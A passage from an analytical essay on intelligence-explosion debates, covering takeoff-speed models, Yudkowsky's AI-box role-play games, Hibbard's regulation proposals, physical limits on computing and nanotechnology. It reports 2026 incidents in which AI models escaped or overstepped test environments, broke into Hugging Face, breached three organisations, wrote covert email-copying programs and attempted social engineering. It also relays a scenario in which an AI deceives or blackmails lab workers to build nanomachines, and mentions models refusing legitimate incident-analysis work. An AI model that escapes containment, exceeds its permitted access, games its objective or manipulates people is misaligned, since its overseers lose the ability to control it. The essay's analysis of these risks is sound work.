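so growth accelerates only if *r* is above 2. At Forethought's middle value of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last, and the explosion would fizzle.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, uses the same assumption to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's staff. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so doubling the overall pace would require software to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she thinks the labour needed may have risen to about ten times as much after several months.

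She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain that employees reported. The match only weakly supports her figure, because METR thought little of the polls. Her figure is also sensitive to the exponent. The range of four to nine would become three to five if labour accounted for two-thirds of research progress, and eight to 27 if it accounted for one-third.

Economists can't yet say how far labour can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 using data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, the two were easy to substitute for each other. In another, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra computing power.

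People are a bottleneck too. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people do 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most twenty times as fast. Anthropic has already found that its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A 100-hour takeoff at *r* = 2 needs a seventyfold speedup, so the human share would have to fall below about 1.4%. If Wallace was right that people would stay in the loop, even for a small part of the work, that would rule out a takeoff in hours.

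METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

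### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most thorough case against a long run of self-improvement, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He can accept that AI speeds up its own development for a while, but he doubts that this would continue until AI was vastly more intelligent than any human. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence.

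One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This puts numbers on Hanson's old point about easy improvements. But chip density doubled roughly 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. So the feedback loop can stay well above its threshold even when ideas get much harder to find.

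Thorstad answers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers measure. Doubling a chip's density doesn't double a computer's intelligence, and chess and weather forecasting have needed exponential growth in computing power to make roughly steady gains. An *r* of 5 for chip density is therefore weak evidence about *r* for research ability. A defender of the loop can reply that software efficiency is a better measure than density, since an AI that needs half the computing power can run as two copies on the same machine and do up to twice the work. It is much more doubtful that a million copies would do a million times the work, especially if they share blind spots.

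He also thinks that any process of improvement eventually runs into a part that won't improve, and that physical limits on hardware would eventually slow growth. The usual reply is that a limit matters only if AI reaches it soon. If software could first become a thousand times more efficient, a limit beyond that would do little to reassure people worried about the next few years.

METR's findings provide some of the evidence Thorstad demanded, since they suggest that AI can speed up AI research. But they cover about one year and a doubling of pace. Thorstad's argument is about what happens over many doublings, and a single doubling is consistent with either an explosion or a burst of growth that fades.

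### Research without people

Yudkowsky expected takeoff to begin when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. According to McCandlish's summary of the METR report, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, so Yudkowsky's forecast that takeoff would take weeks or hours remains untested.

The approach to that point has been gradual and public. Yudkowsky was right that returns would not diminish sharply before AI reached the human level. In programming and mathematics, AI kept improving as it passed most people and then most experts. He also expected self-improving AI to advance through sudden jumps and bottlenecks. As AI has taken on more of the research, progress has so far sped up moderately, which looks more like Christiano's mediocre self-improver. But Yudkowsky's claim was about AI that improves itself without help, and people still direct the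 work and pay for the computers.

If companies do take people out of the loop, researchers can learn a lot by comparing how long the first two doublings of software quality take. A second doubling that took longer than the first would mean that self-improvement was slowing. If the second took 0.71 times as long as the first, *r* in the simple model would be 2. In that case, researchers would have about five months to notice the acceleration and decide what to do if the first doubling took three months, but just over two days if it took 30 hours.

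## Whether a dangerous AI could be contained

A slow takeoff would give people time to correct their mistakes, but in a takeoff lasting hours they would have to rely on precautions already in place. The simplest precaution proposed on the mailing lists was to keep a new AI in a "box", a sealed computer whose only link to the outside world is a text channel to its programmers. The programmers would question the AI and release it only once they believed it was safe.

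Yudkowsky thought a box might hold an AI less capable than a human, but not one far more capable. However well engineers sealed the hardware, somebody would have to talk to the AI, and it could probably persuade that person to release it. As he put it, "Humans are not secure." His opponents answered that they could just say no and couldn't imagine any words that would change their minds. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that they hadn't yet found an argument that would.

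### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky offered to test whether an AI could be contained through a role-play. He would play the AI, and someone who believed containment would work would play the gatekeeper. They would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if he was still in the box at the end. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians list in July that he had played two such games. Nathan Russell, who stood to gain $10, let him out in March, and David McFadzean, who stood to gain $20, let him out in July.

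After the second game Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules for anyone who wanted to try again:

- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count. Nor does escape by another route, such as an internet connection that the gatekeeper allowed for some limited purpose.
- The AI player can't offer real money or other real rewards, but can promise anything within the game and is free to lie.
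- If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply declare that it has supplied one.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can even drop out of character.
- Neither player reveals what happened, apart from the result, unless both agree.

He wanted secrecy so that nobody could read a transcript and claim they would have resisted. Hal Finney, another regular on the lists, suggested that gatekeepers first explain their reasons in public, so that others could judge how firmly they held them.

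Yudkowsky won his first two games, then played three more after people offered him thousands of dollars to convince them. He wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that he won the first of these, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked "the person I turned into when I started to lose".

A single win refutes the claim that no gatekeeper could give in, but five games support little beyond that. Even if the players had been a random sample, three wins in five would fit a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. But they were volunteers, and for the early games Yudkowsky accepted only people who said they couldn't imagine losing. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

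The secrecy is a bigger problem than the small number of games. Without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers accepted the imaginary AI's case or gave in for a reason specific to the game, such as thinking that a surprising result would make people take AI risk seriously. Yudkowsky said only that he had used no bribes or clever trick, and had done it "the hard way". At least one gatekeeper who released him still supported confining AI in a box afterward.

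Higher stakes may also have made gatekeepers more stubborn. Another player, Tuxedage, won a game, then accepted the two highest bids for a rematch to find out whether he had been lucky, and lost both. Including Yudkowsky's last three games, the two men won one of five games played for serious money. A real gatekeeper would have far more at risk than money, but a real AI would have much longer than two hours and, by assumption, would be much better at persuasion than either man.

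### Alternatives to a box

Yudkowsky focused on Friendly AI because an AI that didn't want to harm anyone wouldn't need to be contained. In 2008 he called building one "impossible", meaning that nobody could yet see how to do it, but said that people should do it anyway. He distrusted containment partly because it seemed to offer an easy way around this problem.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought developers could train the right goals into an AI. They would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then use those machines' judgements as the built-in reward for more capable ones. In a 2006 draft on AI risk, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard found this absurd because he expected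 such an AI to be better than any human at telling a happy person from a picture.

Yudkowsky replied in June 2006 that this confused knowing what the programmers meant with wanting it. He argued that the AI would pursue whatever its trained recogniser responded to. While it was weak, it couldn't make molecular faces, so its trainers would have no occasion to teach it that such faces didn't count. By the time it could, their disapproval would be too small a part of its reward to matter. Hibbard had already changed his design so that the AI would keep learning from people's reactions what happiness was, but Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He was right that greater intelligence alone doesn't fix a badly specified goal, but that doesn't mean every trained goal would go so badly wrong.

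Hibbard (2005) thought the politics would be harder than the engineering. The Singularity Institute hoped to build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one, but in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* he found it hard to imagine a small institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. If the institute did win, he expected the American government to take over the project. He was right about the race. Google is now among the leaders, and the Institute's successor isn't competing.

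Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, called instead for a broad public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines. He also wanted international treaties, and public money for the regulated projects to help them outcompete outlaws. He opposed a ban because the benefits of AI would be hard to resist and advancing technology would make secret projects ever easier.

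Few people on the lists agreed with him. Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that the first Summit had no speaker in favour of regulation. He quoted Kurzweil's view that a greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent" measures devised by a lesser one. Kurzweil relied on people merging with AI, so that it would share their values. Hibbard answered that some people's values had caused much misery, and that these people might become far more intelligent than everyone else.

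Regulation also needs time. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, but accepted that regulation would come too late in a very fast takeoff.

Vinge also thought banning research was futile. He put his hope in intelligence amplification, though it might not slow the transition. He wanted that work to be public and its benefits widely available, because secret military research would go on regardless and because humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

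### How persuasive AI has become

An AI in Yudkowsky's box could influence people only through text, and researchers can now measure how well AI changes people's minds that way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers were from AISI, Oxford and two other universities.

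In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average effects on the 100-point scale.

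| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last row covers the 43 who returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. It uses only the AI's results from the second experiment, so the AI's lead there isn't quite comparable with its lead in the other rows.

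The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to give up money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

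These results are a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that text can't persuade them. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. But participants had nothing at stake when they changed their opinions in a survey, whereas a gatekeeper's whole job is to refuse and to assume that the AI may be lying. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from about 13 points to 2. This is less reassuring for containment, because a gatekeeper has to give in only once for the AI to get out.

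The experiment with limits suggests that one easy precaution is to make a boxed AI write short replies slowly. This would make the AI less useful, though, and nobody knows whether it would help against an AI that chose its words far better than any human.

### Tests that reached real computers

Few developers have tried anything like a sealed box. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and gave it access to the web within months. By 2026 the leading companies were selling agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on other computers, because customers pay for AI that can act as well as answer questions. None of these systems was the vastly superhuman AI that the box was meant for, so developers might still seal off such an AI later. The nearest equivalents in 2026 were the isolated environments in which companies tested models' hacking skills, and several of these environments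 failed.

In July, OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, with some of their usual safeguards removed (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, only a narrow connection for installing software. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that connection. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for answers to the test. They also used four accounts on other services without permission.

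*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and counts about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were involved only after Hugging Face's announcement.

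OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, tightened its controls, which slowed its research, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the models had behaved. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a fuller report in August revealed that the agents had communicated through unauthorised channels and worked together.

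OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

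bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes these models' internet access to what Anthropic called a "configuration error", so they hadn't broken out. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation, and that the earliest case dated from April. Anthropic didn't start its review until 23 July, so it had missed the first case for about three months. It suspended its hacking tests the same day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that Anthropic also temporarily halted some AI training and strengthened its security rules.

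Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes a fourth case that Anthropic had disclosed by September, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The rise could reflect closer attention, since the period includes both companies' announcements.

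### What the incidents say about boxes

In these incidents, containment failed with AI well short of superhuman, through connected and misconfigured systems. None would have counted as a win in Yudkowsky's game, because no gatekeeper agreed to release anything. His rules excluded escapes through a limited internet connection because he wanted to test persuasion alone. He had always accepted that a superintelligence might "do something even more creative".

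These environments arguably weren't boxes, because they had network connections and the companies had told the models to attack things. A computer with no connection would have prevented both the July break-in and Anthropic's three cases, but it would also have made the tests less realistic. Anyone who owned a valuable AI would face a similar trade-off between security and usefulness, and would be tempted to connect it to something.

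None of these cases shows an AI persuading someone to let it out. The closest evidence is AISI's August finding, reported by Hindustan Times, that models had tried to manipulate people, a tactic called social engineering. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. That count doesn't show how often models do this or how often it works. The verdict on Yudkowsky's claim about a far superhuman AI is still "not yet tested".

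Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the July attack a significant loss of control. In September a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. The July models escaped their constraints, but Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and OpenAI could still switch its prototype off. The late detection was more worrying, because OpenAI seems to have learned what its models had done only after the attack ended.

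The July attack also matters for Friendly AI, because the models pursued what the test rewarded in a way that nobody at OpenAI wanted. OpenAI found that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths to do so. Yudkowsky had described this kind of gap between what is rewarded and what is wanted to Hibbard. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", so developers can't yet rely on giving an AI goals that would make a box unnecessary either.

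Vinge's hope held up a little better. Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, too many to read quickly by hand. Anthropic's models refused much of this work because of their safety limits, so the staff switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This was a modest form of intelligence amplification, and people caught up only after the fact. No one has yet tested whether it could help them keep pace with a takeoff.

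### Hibbard's rules and the laws of 2026

In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely. He said nobody had ever done so. Three days later Hibbard proposed requiring any machine that could learn and perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial goal. He admitted that he had no experience of regulation and that experts would have to improve the idea.

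He outlined two ways to enforce it. The stricter one would let only a government project build such machines, while the looser one would license private projects that accepted inspectors in their design teams and convinced those inspectors that the design was safe. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and an international body would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

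The closest laws are the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for developers of the most capable general models began in August 2025, and a California law in force since January 2026. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

| Hibbard's proposal | EU and Californian law in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strict rules apply above a level of computing power | Yes: 10²⁵ training operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California |
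| The law prescribes the AI's goal | No |
| Developers need a licence to build | No |
| Inspectors sit in design teams and must approve designs | No: developers assess their own risks and report serious incidents |
| An international body inspects projects under a treaty | No |

Hibbard was right that computing power would be a practical trigger for regulation, but his limit of 10¹⁵ operations a second was far too low. A machine running at that speed would need about 300 years to perform enough operations to reach the EU's threshold. A single Nvidia graphics card from 2025 exceeds his limit at low precision, so his rule would have covered gamers who trained small models at home. He had expected chips to stop improving at around 10¹² operations a second.

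He also thought, correctly, that advanced AI would almost certainly appear first in large computing centres, which governments can find because they use so many machines and people. Any such law would be nearly useless if a mind could run on a desktop computer, as Yudkowsky imagined. By 2023 Yudkowsky himself was calling for an international limit on the computing power used to train AI.

Hibbard also made a political forecast, which has partly held up. He expected serious pressure for regulation only once machines showed real intelligence, which he thought was decades away. He predicted that the public would then reject unregulated AI, just as it would reject unregulated nuclear power. The EU's AI Act came into force 21 years later, so his timing was good. But AI developers can still build first and assess their own systems, which no nuclear regulator would allow, and a movement on the scale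 of environmentalism has yet to form.

METR's stay at Anthropic came closest to his embedded inspectors, but it was voluntary and gave METR no power to block a design.

The July attack also exposed a gap in the laws. The EU's rules mainly cover models that developers put on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release its prototype. California's law goes further by requiring the largest developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for international standards, mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on selling models that fail. Their proposals are much closer to what Hibbard wanted, but testing models before release would not stop one from escaping during the tests.

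## Whether physical limits would slow self-improvement

Some people on the lists expected physics to slow a self-improving AI even if its makers couldn't contain it. They often conflated three claims. The first is that the laws of nature limit how much any machine can compute. The second is that even a brilliant AI needs time to gather matter and energy and put them to use. The third is that an AI would run short of worthwhile improvements long before either of these constrained it.

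### How much computing physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it throws information away. An AND gate does this constantly. It outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the output doesn't reveal which pair went in. The least heat that erasing one bit can produce is

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2016 experimenters flipped a magnetic bit for only 44% more than that.

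Working chips use far more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give figures for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes

700 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules,

or about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But multiplying two 16-bit numbers on an ordinary chip erases many bits, and the gap shrinks in proportion:

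| Assumed bits erased per operation | Basis | Energy used, relative to Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most generous case | 240 million times |
| 4,800 | One for each transistor in a simple 16-bit multiplier | 50,000 times |
| 148,000 | One for every transistor on the chip at every tick of its clock | 1,600 times |

The last row is surely too pessimistic, since most transistors don't switch on every clock cycle. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) made the same extreme assumption about older processors and found a gap of about a thousandfold.

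Present chip technology will probably stop improving well before it reaches Landauer's limit, because transistors need extra energy to be reliable and chips also spend energy charging the wires between them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that efficiency can rise about 200-fold, though anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold is within one standard deviation. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled roughly every 2.7 years. If that pace continued from 2023, chips would reach a 200-fold gain in about 2044.

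Energy use is a serious problem for Kurzweil's timetable, in which $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. Even at the best efficiency Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu expect for calculations on 4-bit numbers, such a computer would draw 21 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors. If it reached Landauer's limit and erased only one bit per calculation, it would still draw 290 kilowatts, and at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a day and a half of electricity would cost more than the machine.

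A computer can avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. In reversible computing, each step keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. Kurzweil discussed the idea in his book. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones, but using them throughout a fast processor would require a very different design.

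Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), asked how fast one kilogram of matter could compute if engineering were no obstacle. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. A computer with energy *E* can therefore do at most

2*E*/π*ħ*

operations per second, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. One kilogram contains *mc*² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

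To reach that figure, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He thought ordinary matter might perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second if each atomic nucleus stored a bit, but even that rate would require almost perfectly reversible computing. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would need more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Lloyd gave no guarantee that anyone could build such a computer.

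Still, 10⁴⁰ is 24 powers of ten above Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. Engineers could fall short of it by a factor of a trillion and still build something with far more raw computing power than all living people combined. The limit therefore gives little reason to expect self-improvement to stop near the human level.

### The Bradbury–Leitl exchange

In May 2002, some members of the Extropians mailing list imagined a superintelligent AI turning the Earth into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible. Robert Bradbury (2002), in *Post Singularity Earth*, replied that an AI "canna trump the laws o physics". It would have to lift material out of the gravity of planets and moons and move it around the solar system. It would also have to get rid of heat, which he imagined would require cooling towers 100 kilometres high on a converted Earth. He expected it to start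 with carbon-rich bodies such as Titan and leave iron planetary cores until last. He thought this would give people at least a thousand years to adapt, making a hard takeoff questionable, "at least in the physical realm".

Eugen Leitl, another frequent poster, granted that there were "kinetic limits to the rate of growth" but pointed out that exponential growth quickly becomes enormous. He said an AI could start with small rocks, which have very little gravity to overcome, and then take apart the Moon. He thought it would dim the Sun within a few years.

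These timescales depend mostly on how fast the AI's machinery could copy itself. Starting from one kilogram, it would take 76 doublings to reach the mass of the Moon, or a little over six years if it doubled every month. Spreading the same growth over Bradbury's thousand years implies a doubling every 13 years, which is less than twice as fast as the present world economy grows. That seems slow for self-copying machines, though transport would add delays that more copying could not remove, such as the twelve years Voyager 2 took to reach Neptune.

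Energy also limits the pace. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes at least 2 × 10³² joules. Collecting that much energy would take about 40 million years using only the sunlight that falls on Earth, or about a week using the Sun's entire output. An AI would therefore have to spend its first years building solar collectors, and how fast it built them would determine how fast it could dismantle planets.

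Leitl also claimed that an AI could transform the Earth's surface in days, using the fuel and soil already there. Bradbury answered that even designing the computronium would take longer than that, because atoms can fill a cubic nanometre in about 10¹⁴⁸ different patterns and no AI could search more than a tiny fraction of them. Leitl replied that the design didn't have to be optimal, and that physical constraints ruled out most of the patterns. Leitl had the better argument, because a protein also has an astronomical number of possible shapes, and modern AI predicts the right one without trying them all.

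His forecasting was less successful. In the same message he said people could make computronium "with current technology, after ~decade of R&D". More than two decades later, companies still make processors by printing circuits on silicon wafers. He might answer that nobody funded the decade of R&D he had in mind.

### Heat, power and the off switch

Bradbury also argued that people might not let an AI grow. He wrote that a fast-thinking AI would have to be compact, because signals can't travel faster than light. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock tick of an H100 chip, for example. Bradbury reasoned that a compact AI would draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so people would notice it and could unplug it.

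He cited work by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas on machines that copy themselves by consuming living things. Freitas calculated in 2000 that they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by only about 4°C. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect. Consuming the biosphere in six days, as Leitl's claim about the Earth's surface would suggest, would release heat about a hundred times as fast.

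Bradbury saw two ways around this. An AI might take, say, 1% of the processing time on every computer in the world, or it might send a tiny self-copying machine to a nearby asteroid. He estimated that an asteroid one kilometre in radius could hold 4 × 10²⁰ human-equivalent minds, before deducting space for power and cooling. Leitl thought each mind would need about as much room as a glass of water, which reduces the total to about 17 trillion, still some two thousand for every person alive.

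Large AI systems are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs. But heat shows only that computers are running, and a company that runs them for profit expects them to produce heat. Bradbury's heat alarm would therefore be better at detecting a secret AI in the desert than one operating inside its owner's data centre.

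Bradbury's thousand-year estimate also applies to an AI's physical growth, as he noted. He measured the Singularity's "severity" by how much matter and energy an AI could capture in the shortest time. An AI could become far more intelligent than people without this growth, using the computers it already had.

### Why nanotechnology mattered so much

A mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person would experience a year in about half a minute. If it had to wait a month for parts from a factory, the wait would feel like about eighty thousand years. Advocates of a hard takeoff therefore needed a way for the AI to act on the world quickly, and most relied on molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves.

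The engineer K. Eric Drexler had made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours there would be 68 billion machines, and given enough raw material they would together weigh a ton within a day. That is well within Vinge's 100 hours. The copying speed isn't absurd, since some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, but they soon run out of food.

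In his 2006 chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky described how an AI with only an internet connection might get such machines:

1. It learns to design proteins that fold into shapes with the functions it wants.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order.
3. It pays, blackmails or deceives someone into mixing the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps through sound.
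5. That machine builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology.

He imagined that this might take about a week from when a fast-thinking AI could solve the protein folding problem.

AI has since largely solved one part of it, predicting the structures of proteins. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most proteins in an international contest about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. Two years later its database contained predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Researchers can also design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and laboratories will mail the resulting proteins to customers. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers for work on structure prediction and protein design. Nobody has turned any of this into a general-purpose machine that builds other machines.

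AlphaFold's example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's scenario, because AlphaFold predicts protein structures and can't plan the later steps. He was also right that AI could master folding without simulating every possible shape. But his scenario suggests that folding is the main obstacle and that the rest would follow in days. In practice, biologists who can predict a protein's shape still need a lot of slow laboratory work to learn what the protein does and how it behaves among thousands of others. A far more intelligent AI might need fewer experiments, though it's hard to see how it would need none.

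Molecular nanotechnology remains hypothetical. Physicists have been able to push single atoms into place since 1989, and chemists can make molecules with moving parts and fold DNA into small structures, but none of these techniques is close to a machine that can build most things, including a copy of itself. In 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley argued in an exchange with Drexler that mechanical "fingers" could never place atoms freely, because they would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that his designs used no such fingers, and that cells already contain molecular machines that build to instructions. The US National Research Council concluded in a 2006 review that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, and that is still roughly true.

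Without nanotechnology, an AI would have to rely on ordinary factories and robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) still expects rapid technological progress to cause an "industrial explosion", in which industrial growth keeps speeding up. Its model of research gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical work and equipment the remaining 0.3. A thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories then amounts to about 126 times as much research effort, before allowing for duplicated work. This result assumes that thought can replace experiments almost without limit. If some experiments take six months and can't be shortened, the gain will be much smaller.

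### S-curves

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early designs of digital money, made a different objection in 2011. He accepted that computers could help improve computers and that growth might look exponential, or even faster, for a time. But he argued that all such curves eventually flatten into an S shape, because the number of particles available limits how much information anyone can process. Even an expanding civilisation can reach only the matter within a growing sphere, so in the long run its resources increase at most with the cube of time.

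One reader replied that Lloyd's limits are so high they might as well be infinite. The neuroscientist and inventor Jeff Hawkins had made much the same objection as Szabo, that exponential growth always exhausts its resources. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* answers that the limits "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system".

The equation for the simplest S-curve shows why both sides can be right. If an AI's ability is *A* and its ceiling is *K*, then

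*dA*/*dt* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*).

Here *k* is the growth rate far below the ceiling. When *A* is a tenth of *K*, the growth rate is only 10% below *k*. Going from a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second to Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ takes 83 doublings, and the slowdown would be barely noticeable until the last three or four. Szabo was right that growth has to level off, but we can't infer from this whether it will do so before AI far surpasses people.

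A limit on computing is also different from a limit on intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence, and Lloyd's calculation covers only speed. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh accepts that machines probably have higher physical limits than brains, but sees little reason to assume that the limits of intelligence are far beyond our own. AI already far surpasses the best people at Go and some kinds of programming, so human ability isn't a general limit. It could still be near the limit for tasks such as forecasting politics, where much of the outcome may be unpredictable.

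Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several ceilings that an AI might reach long before the ultimate one. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what the chip allows. The training data may lack what an AI needs to learn certain skills. Software efficiency also has a ceiling, so a program already running at a quarter of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice more.

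Ord also considers how long one round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. It ranges from seconds for the software that surrounds a model and directs its work, to months for better training methods, and could be decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Growth can accelerate towards infinity only if the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero, which he considers very unlikely.

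A minimum time per doubling can rule out a mathematical singularity without making growth much easier for people to cope with. In Yudkowsky's example, engineers run on the chips they design, and infinitely many doublings in speed fit into three years. If no doubling can take less than a month, only six fit into those three years, but the chips then keep doubling monthly, which is still growth of about 4,000-fold a year.

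Szabo's more useful objection was about learning. Working with programs that improve by trial and error, he found that they learned about the world only to the extent that their simulations matched it. He expected large gains where simulation was easy and small ones elsewhere. He didn't foresee how much AI would learn from text, but AI has recently progressed faster in mathematics and programming than in work that is harder to check, which fits his expectation well.

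### What held back AI developers in 2025 and 2026

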